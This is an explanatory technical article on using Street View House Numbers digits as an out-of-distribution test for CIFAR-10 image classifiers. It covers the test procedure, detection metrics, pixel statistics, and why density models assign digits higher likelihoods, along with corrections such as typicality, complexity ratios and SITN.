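# Street View House Numbers as an out-of-distribution test for CIFAR-10 classifiers

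## The two datasets, the test and its measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of labelled examples. A standard network has no label for "none of these", so it divides its probability among the listed labels for any picture and returns the most probable one. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying pictures of a kind the network wasn't trained on, so that users can disregard its labels for them.

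To study the problem, researchers need images that they know are unlike the network's training data. Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a collection of house-number digits, is a popular choice for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in the same image format. The network assigns each digit to one of its ten classes, such as airplane or frog, and researchers check whether its outputs indicate that the image doesn't belong to any of them.

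*In-distribution* images come from the same source as the training data, here CIFAR-10, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) images come from a different source, here SVHN. "Objects" means CIFAR-10 images and "digits" means SVHN images. The *assigned class* is the CIFAR-10 class that a network gives to a digit, which is always wrong. Researchers usually classify SVHN as *far-OOD*, meaning that it bears little resemblance to the training data.

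### Two sets of small photographs

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 6,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The dataset is split into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

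SVHN came out of work at Google on reading house numbers in Street View photographs to improve maps. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, by Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), describes how they built it. They downloaded a large set of street photographs from urban areas in various countries and ran a house-number detector over them. The detector slides a window across each photograph and scores each position. Netzer and colleagues deliberately set a low passing score, because a stricter one would have kept only the house numbers that were easiest to detect. As a result, 99% of the patches sent for human screening contained no house number. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, removed these patches, then located and transcribed each digit in the rest.

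The OOD test uses the cropped version of the dataset. Netzer and colleagues took the box around each digit, extended its shorter side, usually the width, to make a square, and resized the square to 32 by 32 pixels. This keeps the digit's proportions but also includes whatever is beside it, often another digit. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* has an example with the number 69, whose two boxes are 32 pixels high, 12 or 13 wide and one pixel apart. A square centred on the 6 includes more than two thirds of the 9.

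According to the same card, the 26,032 test digits come from 13,068 house-number images, about two digits per sign. Digits from the same sign share paint, lighting and blur, and parts of one may appear in another's crop. An error bar that treats all 26,032 digits as independent samples is therefore too narrow.

Digits in the original photographs varied in height from 9 to 403 pixels, with a median of 28, so resizing them to 32 pixels enlarged at least half of them. A 9-pixel digit grew about 3.6 times, and a 403-pixel digit shrank by a factor of more than 12. Some digits are hard even for people to read. Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the test set at 98.0%. On the digits that their best model got wrong, people scored 82% when the digit was at most 25 pixels high and 100% when it was taller than 75. Legibility doesn't matter for OOD detection, since an unreadable digit counts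 as an OOD image just as a clear one does.

### The test, step by step

The procedure has few steps, though two of them are easy to get wrong.

1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then freeze it.
2. Normalise all test images, objects and digits alike, with the mean and standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 training images.
3. Put the network in evaluation mode and run the 10,000 test objects and the 26,032 test digits through it. Ignore the digit labels.
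4. Record the assigned class, the confidence and the entropy for every digit, and the same outputs for every object.
5. Compare the two groups.

Normalising means subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation, usually for the red, green and blue channels separately. If the CIFAR-10 mean for red were 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.25, a red value of 0.75 would enter the network as 1, whether it came from a CIFAR-10 image or an SVHN image. Normalising the digits with SVHN's own mean would require knowing beforehand which images were digits, which is what a detector is supposed to find out.

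Evaluation mode changes how batch normalisation, a common type of layer, rescales the network's internal activations. In training mode the layer computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images, while in evaluation mode it uses values stored from training. If a researcher leaves the layer in training mode and feeds in a batch containing only digits, it rescales their activations using the digits' own statistics.

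van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, warned that skipping either precaution makes the problem "artificially simple". They were writing about an easier-looking pair, a network trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), but the reasoning carries over. A deployed system is unlikely to receive a whole batch of unrelated OOD images at once, and one image with odd activations is enough to make an entire batch stand out. A published score on digits is therefore hard to interpret unless its authors state how they handled both steps.

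For the CIFAR-10 test, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, for 75 passes through the training data, with random flips and crops of the images. It classified 94.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The network has no equivalent accuracy on SVHN, because none of its classes is a digit. A script could still compute a meaningless "accuracy" there, because both datasets store their labels as the integers 0 to 9. Label 3 is "cat" in CIFAR-10, for example, so the script would count a photograph of a 3 as correct whenever the network classified it as a cat.

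Researchers also run the test in reverse, training a network on SVHN's ten digit classes and using CIFAR-10 as the source of foreign images. Results from one direction do not transfer to the other, so any figure for "CIFAR-10 and SVHN" needs to come with its direction. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) did not test the two datasets against each other, but they trained a DenseNet on each and tested both networks on the same 48,925 foreign images, mostly everyday scenes and objects. They set a threshold on the largest class probability so as to keep 95% of the in-distribution images. At that threshold, 12.2% of the foreign images passed as in-distribution for the SVHN network and 40.9% for the CIFAR-10 network. A network trained on house numbers, which vary less than animals and vehicles do, seems better able to detect foreign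 images.

### From class scores to confidence and entropy

The last layer of a CIFAR-10 network produces ten raw scores, one per class, called logits. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities. If z₁ to z₁₀ are the logits, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

The ten results are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the logit for "bird" is 5 for some digit and the other nine logits are 0. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "bird" is 148.4 / 157.4, or 0.943, and each other class gets about 0.006. If the logit for "bird" were 2, its probability would be 0.451. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to all ten logits doesn't change the probabilities.

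*Confidence* is the largest of the ten probabilities, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It cannot fall below 0.1, its value when all ten probabilities are equal. DeVries and Taylor use the word differently, for an additional network output trained to predict whether the classification will be right.

*Predictive entropy* takes all ten probabilities into account:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₀ ln p₁₀).

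The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 10, about 2.303 nats, when all ten classes are equally probable. A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. For the digit with a "bird" logit of 5, the entropy is 0.345 nats, and with a logit of 2 it is 1.895 nats.

Confidence and entropy usually move in opposite directions, but two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. If the network splits its probability evenly between "bird" and "airplane", confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 0.693 nats. If it gives 0.5 to "bird" and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining nine classes, confidence is still 0.5 but entropy rises to 1.792 nats. A detector that uses confidence gives both images the same score, while one that uses entropy ranks the second as more suspicious.

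### Measuring the separation

Confidence and entropy can both serve as a *detection score*, a number for each image that ranks images from in-distribution to OOD. A good score puts objects at one end and digits at the other. Researchers measure this separation in several ways, all based on a threshold. The detector accepts images on one side of the threshold and rejects those on the other.

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUROC*. The curve plots the share of objects accepted against the share of digits accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen digit. For example, if three objects have confidence scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and two digits have 0.95 and 0.50, the object scores higher in four of the six object–digit pairs, so the AUROC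 is 4/6, or 0.667. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ordinary softmax network of van Amersfoort and colleagues reached 0.906 on the full test, which means it put roughly 24 million of the about 260 million pairs in the wrong order.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *FPR95* uses only the threshold that accepts 95% of one group, and reports the error rate on the other. Researchers disagree about which group the 95% applies to.

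DeVries and Taylor count in-distribution images as the positive class. The threshold then accepts 95% of the objects, and FPR95 is the share of digits that slip through with them. Other researchers count the OOD images as positive, since these are what a detector is looking for. Their threshold catches 95% of the digits, and FPR95 is the share of objects that it rejects by mistake. An FPR95 of 25% describes quite different situations:

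| Positive class | What the threshold guarantees | What an FPR95 of 25% means |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 9,500 of 10,000 objects accepted | 6,508 of 26,032 digits accepted as objects |
| Digits | about 24,730 of 26,032 digits rejected | 2,500 of 10,000 objects rejected as digits |

In the first case, about 41% of the images the system accepts are digits. In the second, the system rejects a quarter of the objects and accepts about 1,300 digits. A user can set the first threshold with objects alone, whereas the second requires a sample of digits. FPR95 values reported under different conventions are not comparable, and converting one into the other requires the full curve.

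One network can also have a better AUROC than another but a worse FPR95. DeVries and Taylor tested two networks trained on CIFAR-10 against shrunken photographs from TinyImageNet, a 200-class image collection, using the largest class probability as the score. The DenseNet had a better AUROC than the WideResNet (93.2% against 91.0%) but a worse FPR95 (44.9% against 41.0%). It ranked the images better overall, but it accepted more TinyImageNet images at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

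A less common measure is *detection error*, the equally weighted average of the share of CIFAR-10 images rejected and the share of SVHN images accepted, at the threshold where that average is lowest. If FPR95 is 25%, detection error is at most 15%, whichever dataset is treated as positive, because the FPR95 threshold has error rates of 5% and 25%.

The last of the standard measures is the area under the precision–recall curve, or *AUPR*. Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the positive class, and recall is the share of the positive class that the detector flags. In the five-image example, suppose digits are the positive class and images are flagged in order of rising confidence. The first image (0.50) is a digit, so precision is 1. The second digit (0.95) is the fourth image flagged, so precision there is 2/4, or 0.5. Averaging the precision at the two digits, a usual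 way to compute the area, gives 0.75. If objects are the positive class and images are flagged in order of falling confidence, the result is 0.81. Careful authors report both values, as AUPR-Out when digits are positive and AUPR-In when objects are.

### What the unequal set sizes do

The SVHN test set is 2.6 times as large as CIFAR-10's, so digits make up 72.2% of the 36,032 images in the two sets combined. This proportion does not affect AUROC or FPR95, which use rates computed within each set. It does affect AUPR, because precision is computed across both. A detector that assigns scores at random has a precision roughly equal to the positive class's share of the images, so chance level is 0.722 for AUPR-Out and 0.278 for AUPR-In. A score of 0.75 is therefore barely better than chance for AUPR-Out but well above it for AUPR-In.

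DeVries and Taylor's results show roughly how large the effect is. Their CIFAR-10 DenseNet had an AUROC of 94.1% on both iSUN, a set of 8,925 scene photographs, and the pool of 48,925 images that includes iSUN. AUPR-In fell from 95.8% on iSUN to 87.6% on the pool, and AUPR-Out rose from 91.3% to 98.3%. The two sets also differ in content, so size may not explain all of the change, but it probably explains most of it because the AUROC stayed the same.

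Accuracy on the two test sets combined has a similar limit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues mixed the sets, rejected the images on which the network was least certain, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every digit as an error. They regard this as closer to actual deployment than AUROC, because a system in use has to handle both out-of-distribution images and its own mistakes on ordinary ones. Before any rejection, a flawless CIFAR-10 classifier gets all 10,000 objects right and all 26,032 digits wrong, for an accuracy of 27.8%. A network that matches their ResNet-18's 94.1% accuracy on objects starts at 26.1%. If the detector then removes only digits, the flawless classifier reaches 55.5% once half of the images are gone, and 100% only after 72.2% are gone. When accuracy is plotted against the share of images rejected, a low curve on the left therefore results from the set sizes and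 is little evidence of the network's quality.

Drawing 10,000 digits at random would remove the imbalance, and both chance levels of AUPR and the cap on accuracy would become 0.5. The share of digits in either mixture is not an estimate of how often out-of-distribution images turn up in use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of digits and wrongly rejects 25% of objects, and only one incoming image in a hundred is a digit. Then fewer than 4% of the images it rejects are digits, compared with about 91% in the standard mixture at the same error rates.

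### Which digits: the splits of SVHN

SVHN contains 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 "extra" digits. Netzer and colleagues collected the extra digits with a much stricter detector setting and describe them as easier than the rest. They present the training and test sets as produced by the same procedure, and for over a decade most users assumed the two were interchangeable.

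Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that they are not. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how different two sets of images are. To compute it, one passes both sets through a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and takes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the resulting features for each set. The distance is then

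FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean more similar sets. Xiao and colleagues drew two non-overlapping samples of 10,000 from the training part and one from the test part, and repeated this with five random seeds. The two training samples lay 3.3 apart on average, the training and test samples 16.7. For CIFAR-10 both distances were 5.2. When they pooled SVHN's training and test parts, shuffled them and split them again, the gap vanished, with 3.3 for both comparisons.

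Xiao and colleagues suggest that the mismatch went unnoticed for so long because it hardly affects the task SVHN was made for. Networks trained to read digits had nearly the same loss on the original split as on the reshuffled one. The difference appeared in density models, which learn without labels to assign a probability density to whole images. A diffusion model and one type of variational autoencoder, both trained on the original training set, gave higher likelihoods to the test images than to the training images, the reverse of what one would expect. Xiao and colleagues infer that the test set covers the same kinds of image as the training set but contains a larger share of easy ones.

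They did not measure whether the mismatch also shifts a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, but it could if easy and hard digits get different confidences. If so, the choice of split matters when a researcher tunes a detector on SVHN training digits, as sometimes happens, and reports results on the test digits, or compares a score from one part with a published score from another. Stating the split takes only a few words, and if a paper reports only "SVHN", readers can't tell whether its digits came from the test part, which is the usual choice, the training part or the easier half-million.

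## Colour, contrast and detail in the pixels

A network receives a 32 by 32 colour image as 3,072 numbers: a red, green and blue value at each of 1,024 positions. Researchers have compared these numbers for objects and digits mainly to explain why density models trained on the objects assign higher probability to the digits than to the objects. The same measurements also show how unusual a digit's raw pixel values are for a classifier trained on the objects.

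### Colour and contrast

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues divided all pixel values by 256 and computed the mean and variance of each of the 3,072 values in an image across each dataset. The SVHN means all lie within the range of the CIFAR-10 means. At every position, the two datasets' means differ by less than 38 on the original 256-level scale.

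The variances differ more clearly. Nalisnick and colleagues report each channel's variance summed over the 1,024 positions. The table gives these sums and the standard deviation each implies for an average position. The channels are presumably in the usual order of red, green and blue.

| Channel | Variance, objects | Variance, digits | Std. deviation, objects (levels) | Std. deviation, digits (levels) |
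|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 61.9 | 49.6 | 63 | 56 |
| Green | 59.2 | 52.7 | 62 | 58 |
| Blue | 68.1 | 53.6 | 66 | 59 |

SVHN images have 11% to 21% less pixel variance than CIFAR-10 images, depending on the channel, so their standard deviation is only 6% to 11% smaller. Nalisnick and colleagues don't state which splits they used to calculate these variances, although they measured density on the SVHN test set. The choice of split could change the figures a little, because Xiao and colleagues found that the digits in the official SVHN training and test sets differ.

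The variances are also an indirect measure of contrast. Each is calculated at the same position across many images, so it combines the contrast within images with differences in overall brightness between them. For example, a set of images, each a different solid colour, would have a high variance but no contrast within any image.

### Smoothness and compressed size

Detail in an image is harder to define than colour. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, estimated it with lossless image compression. A compressor such as PNG saves space wherever it can predict a pixel from its neighbours, so a plain wall takes fewer bits than foliage. They measured complexity as the length of the compressed image in bits, excluding the file header, divided by 3,072.

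When CIFAR-10 training images and SVHN test digits are ranked by compressed size, with large sizes treated as suspicious, the AUROC is 0.077, so the digit compresses to the smaller size in about 92% of object–digit pairs. Compressed size separates the two datasets far better than average colour or variance does. The table that reports this AUROC names PNG as the compressor, but some of its other values match those listed elsewhere for FLIF, a newer format.

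Part of this smoothness may arise because SVHN's makers enlarged at least half of the digits, which fills in pixels by interpolation without adding detail. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites an example of this problem with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. A detector's AUROC was 0.999 when researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match the faces and 0.502 when they shrank the faces to match CIFAR-10. For SVHN, neither that paper nor the one by Serrà and colleagues separates the effect of enlargement from that of the plain scenes.

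### Density models give digits the higher likelihood

A density model can score any new image, so it could in principle protect a classifier. *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule that rejects any image whose density is below the lowest training-image density minus a margin. The system then reports equal probabilities for all classes. This rule catches out-of-distribution images only if they get lower densities than the training images, and the same five authors had shown a year earlier that digits usually get higher densities.

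In that 2018 study they trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10. A normalising flow is an invertible network that turns an image x into a vector z of the same length, and it computes the log-density of the image as

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

The first term measures how probable z is under a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around the image.

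Nalisnick and colleagues report log-densities, which they call log-likelihoods, in bits per dimension. This is roughly the number of bits that an ideal compressor based on the model would need for the image, divided by 3,072, so a lower value means a higher likelihood. Their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 on its training images, 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN test images. For a whole image, that is about 10,600 bits for a CIFAR-10 test image and 7,300 for an SVHN test image. A Glow model trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on the same SVHN images. The CIFAR-10 model's average was only 16% higher, even though it was not trained on digits.

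The whole distribution of likelihoods is higher for digits than for objects, so a few extreme digits do not account for the result. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same ordering with a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, and with a variational autoencoder. Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. Stopping the training early would not have helped, since digits had the higher likelihood throughout. The problem disappears when Glow is trained on SVHN instead, as it then gives objects lower likelihoods than digits.

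As a detection score, the likelihood does much worse than chance. Serrà and colleagues, again training on objects and testing on digits, obtained an AUROC of 0.083 with both Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Bomatter and colleagues compared the two test sets with a newer kind of flow and got 0.105. They got 0.980 in the reverse direction, with the flow trained on SVHN.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused the digits' higher likelihoods. Digits had slightly lower log p(z) than objects, as hoped, but their higher volume terms outweighed this difference. To test the suspicion, they built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. Digits still received higher likelihoods, so the volume term cannot be the whole explanation.

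### The effect in a single Gaussian pixel

A model of one pixel is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance s. The log-density of a pixel value x is

ln p(x) = −½ ln(2πs) − (x − μ)² / (2s).

Now take data with the same mean μ but with variance v. The average of (x − μ)² is v by definition, so the expected log-density is

−½ ln(2πs) − v / (2s).

Training fixes s, so the first term is the same for all data. The second term is a penalty proportional to the variance of the data, v. If s = 1 and the data are like the training data, with v = 1, the expected log-density is −0.919 − 0.5 = −1.419 nats. For data with half that variance, it is −0.919 − 0.25 = −1.169 nats. The unfamiliar data score 0.25 nats higher because they stay closer to the mean, where the density is highest. Data that always equalled the mean would score −0.919 nats.

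Nalisnick and colleagues derive a version of this for the constant-volume Glow. They approximate the log-density around a point x₀ by a second-order expansion and assume that both datasets have their mean there. The linear terms then cancel, and the expected difference between digits and objects is

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_digits − Σ_objects)],

where ∇² log p is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the log-density curves, and the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. With a Gaussian distribution of variance σ² for z, and the variances in the table above, this becomes

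(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²).

The formula has one α for each colour channel, and its value depends on the network's weights. Because the square of α cannot be negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for digits whatever the weights are. That would explain why further training and averaging over several models made so little difference. The authors write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

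They call the expansion a crude approximation, and it depends on several assumptions, including that the new data and the model have equal means. If the means differ by m, the penalty becomes (v + m²) / (2s). At a red pixel with the average variances in the table, a difference of about 28 levels would cancel the digits' advantage. The largest difference could be as high as 38, so the explanation works only if most positions differ by much less.

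The derivation also treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, so it ignores correlations between pixels, which matter a great deal. Independent Gaussians fitted to the objects' variances in the table give the digits an average advantage of 0.125 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues measured a gap of 1.075 bits between test digits and test objects, more than eight times as large.

### What neighbouring pixels add

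Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, and a good density model learns how similar they are. Suppose a model gives two adjacent pixels a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are independent and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. For data like the training data, the penalty is ½(1.9/1.9 + 0.1/0.1) = 1 nat. For smoother data, with the same variance at each pixel but a correlation of 0.95, the two variances become 1.95 and 0.05, and the penalty falls to ½(1.95/1.9 + 0.05/0.1) = 0.763 nats. This reduction of 0.237 nats is almost as large as the one from halving the single pixel's variance. An image has thousands of such pairs, so greater smoothness could account for much of the gap that the independent-pixel calculation misses.

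Serrà and colleagues tested two artificial datasets that show how strong this effect is. Every pixel value is random in the first, while each image in the second is a single random colour. Individual pixel values have the same distribution in both sets, spread evenly over all 256 levels with a standard deviation of about 74 levels. A model that treated pixels as independent would give both sets the same average score, lower than that of the CIFAR-10 images, whose pixels vary less. Glow ranked the two sets at opposite extremes. Its likelihood gave an AUROC of 1.000 for the noise and 0.024 for the plain colours, so the plain images nearly always got higher likelihoods than the model's own training images.

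Serrà and colleagues conclude that complexity is the main cause. Across all their datasets, compressed size and likelihood had correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Including blank images and pure noise makes a strong correlation easier to get, but the two scores also performed almost equally badly on SVHN, with AUROCs of 0.077 for compressed size and 0.083 for the likelihood from a large neural network. The network was trained on 45,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 training set, with the remaining tenth held out for validation.

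Another of their experiments does not separate the effect of complexity from that of variance. They averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks of pixels and found that the likelihood rose at each step, which they attribute to falling complexity. But averaging also reduces variance, by a factor of four for blocks of two by two pixels. An experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues has the same problem. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both objects and digits, but it both weakened fine detail and lowered the variance.

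Bomatter and colleagues tested the effect of changing image quality while keeping the subjects the same. They used CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, and compared the likelihoods of damaged and undamaged images. Lowering the contrast gave an AUROC of 0.19 and Gaussian blur gave 0.20, so the damaged images usually had the higher likelihoods. Four kinds of added noise gave 1.00. Blurring or lowering the contrast of images of animals and vehicles shifted the likelihood in the same direction as replacing those objects with digits.

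A related explanation is that the two datasets share *low-level features*, such as edges, gradients and patches of even colour. *SR-OOD* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adopts this as a working claim, based on earlier studies. A model that has learned how colour usually changes between neighbouring pixels in photographs of animals can apply that knowledge to a photograph of a wall. The small difference between the two Glow models' results on digits, 2.389 against 2.057 bits per dimension, fits this account. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), flows trained on raw images are especially prone to the problem because their design favours correlations between pixels over the meaning of the picture.

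The three explanations are compatible. Shared features explain why the model can predict digits at all, while low variance and smoothness explain why digits are easier for it to predict than objects. None of them fully explains why so many kinds of network behave this way. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranks the CIFAR-10 test images by density under many separately trained models and finds that smooth images with large even regions rank highest, whatever the architecture. It leaves the reason an open question.

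### Correcting the likelihood

Reversing the score, so that high likelihoods count as out-of-distribution, would raise the AUROC on digits above 0.9, but it would also classify pure noise as in-distribution. Researchers have therefore looked for corrections that detect inputs with either unusually high or unusually low likelihoods.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue that training images should have typical likelihoods, so both unusually high and unusually low values should count as suspicious. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every random draw lies about √3,072, or 55, units away, so a point at the centre is nothing like the draws despite its higher density. For a single image, the score is the distance between its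 log-likelihood and the average for the training set.

With this kind of two-sided score, Serrà and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.845 on digits using Glow, and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.790 with their flow. Serrà and colleagues also quote only 0.420 for the original typicality test, applied to batches of two images, and don't explain the discrepancy. The explanation is also disputed. Bomatter and colleagues cite Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who instead blame errors in the models' density estimates.

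The wide spread of likelihoods among CIFAR-10 images weakens the typicality score in practice. In the two test sets combined, CIFAR-10 images have both the highest and the lowest likelihoods, so the score ranks plain-looking CIFAR-10 images as the most out-of-distribution. On CelebA faces, whose likelihoods overlap heavily with those of CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC is 0.421.

**Complexity correction.** Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size of an image from its negative log-likelihood:

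S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high S means that the density model needs many bits compared with a general-purpose compressor. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits for an object and 2.4 for a digit, while the compressor needs 4.5 and 3.0. The object's score is −1.0 and the digit's is −0.6, so the digit ranks as more suspicious even though its likelihood is higher. The score is equivalent to a *likelihood ratio*, since one can treat the compressor as a second model that assigns the image a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length.

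The result depends heavily on the compressor. With Glow, the AUROC on digits was 0.787 with PNG, 0.950 with FLIF and 0.974 with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues also report that larger models do better, with the AUROC rising from 0.783 for a medium-sized Glow to 0.950 for a large one. That comparison is nominally for PNG, but elsewhere they give the large model's AUROC as 0.950 with FLIF and 0.787 with PNG. The PNG value would mean almost no improvement over the medium-sized model.

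These figures may also be slightly too favourable because the object images came from the training set. Computed with Glow and FLIF, the same score separated CIFAR-10 test images from training images with an AUROC of 0.618. A score that detected only differences between datasets would give 0.5.

The second model in the ratio can also be another neural network. Ren and others train it on randomly altered copies of the training images, so that it learns their general background statistics but less of their content. Dividing one density by the other should cancel what the two models have in common. Serrà and colleagues quote an AUROC of 0.912 for this method. Sun and colleagues list several variants. In one, the second model trains on a separate collection of outlier images, and in another it uses only a small neighbourhood around each pixel. Unlike a file compressor, these methods require an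 extra network and, in some cases, extra data.

The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) takes the average log-likelihood over several density models and subtracts the variance between them, on the theory that the models' likelihoods will vary more on out-of-distribution images. Choi, Jang and Alemi, who developed the method, reported an AUROC of 1.000 on digits. Bomatter and colleagues trained five models to reproduce it and got 0.332. The variance between their models was about the same for digits as for objects, so subtracting it barely changed how the images ranked. The earlier success may have depended on details of the original models.

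### Diffusion models and tests on the noise

More recent generative models have the same bias. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time, and researchers can use its accuracy at this task to compute an approximate likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that image complexity strongly affects the parts of this likelihood that come from the least noisy steps, and proposes a corrected likelihood ratio. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias in rectified flows, which transform noise into images along a continuous path. The paper uses likelihoods to guess whether an image was part of the training data, and simple images can distort those guesses.

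Bomatter and colleagues avoid the likelihood altogether. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a continuous flow trained to turn Gaussian noise into CIFAR-10 images, and runs it backwards from an image to its noise. If the image resembles the training data, the 3,072 resulting numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Two statistics test whether they do:

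1. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the 3,072 values with the normal curve.
2. The variation in the power spectrum, divided by its mean, detects repeating patterns. It is about 1 for independent noise and higher when values at different positions are related.

The method converts each statistic into a rank among held-out CIFAR-10 images and uses the higher of the two ranks as the score. This requires no OOD images, and a user can choose in advance what share of CIFAR-10 images to reject by mistake. The AUROC on digits was 0.946 (95% confidence interval 0.943 to 0.949).

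The next table lists AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The 2019 column gives results from Serrà and colleagues, who compared CIFAR-10 training images with SVHN test images, using their own Glow model except where a figure is marked as quoted. The 2026 column gives results from Bomatter and colleagues, who used test images from both datasets. They included DoSE for comparison, which measures how typical an image's likelihood and the two components of that likelihood are among the training images.

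| Score | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Two-sided likelihood (typicality) | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| Complexity correction with PNG | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Complexity correction with FLIF | 0.950 | – |
| Complexity correction with JPEG2000 | 0.974 | – |
| Likelihood ratio with a background model | 0.912 (quoted) | – |
| WAIC | 1.000 (quoted) | 0.332 |
| DoSE | – | 0.802 |
| SITN | – | 0.946 |

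The two groups' results for the likelihood and the PNG correction agree closely, which is reassuring because the groups used different models seven years apart. SITN's lead over the complexity correction is less certain because Bomatter and colleagues tested that correction only with PNG, the weakest of the three compressors on digits. The older results with FLIF and JPEG2000 are as good as SITN's or better.

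SITN compares better on other pairs of datasets. When the training images were CelebA faces, it detected digits with an AUROC of 0.986, while the PNG correction's AUROC fell to 0.077. However, the flow fails to turn large areas of constant colour into proper Gaussian noise, so the first statistic flags CIFAR-10 images with blank backgrounds along with digits.

Another approach is to compute the likelihood of an input together with the model's prediction for it. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) do this with a diffusion model trained on inputs paired with their correct outputs. In their simulations of fluid flow, the likelihood of the input alone had no clear relation to the size of the error, and one unfamiliar dataset had the highest likelihoods despite large errors. The combined likelihood tracked the errors well. They also tested the method on a CIFAR-10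 classifier trained with only a tenth of the usual number of trucks. Classes on which the classifier was less accurate had lower combined likelihoods, and trucks had the lowest.

### What reaches the classifier

Digits are normalised with the CIFAR-10 mean and standard deviation before they reach a CIFAR-10 classifier. After normalisation, CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 1 in each channel. Digits have a standard deviation of about 0.9, based on the variances in the first table, and their average at any position differs from that of CIFAR-10 images by at most about 0.6. A check for unusual brightness, colour or contrast would fail to flag most digits. Even in likelihood, where the two sets differ most, digits stay within the range of CIFAR-10 images.

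The digit images fall within the range of the object images on each separate measurement, but the two datasets still differ. SITN would be unlikely to reach 0.946 if pixels were related to one another in the same way in both. However, a classifier is trained only to tell ten classes apart, and it can do that without recording how smooth an image is or how well it compresses.

Compressed size is also a useful baseline for detectors. If small sizes count as suspicious, the figure from Serrà and colleagues becomes an AUROC of 0.923 on digits, without any neural network. The ordinary softmax network of van Amersfoort and colleagues reached 0.906, although on test objects rather than training objects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because choosing the direction of the compression score requires knowing in advance that digits are simpler than objects. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs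 are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10, the same rule scores 0.517, barely above chance, and on pure noise it scores 0.

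## Background, layout and meaning

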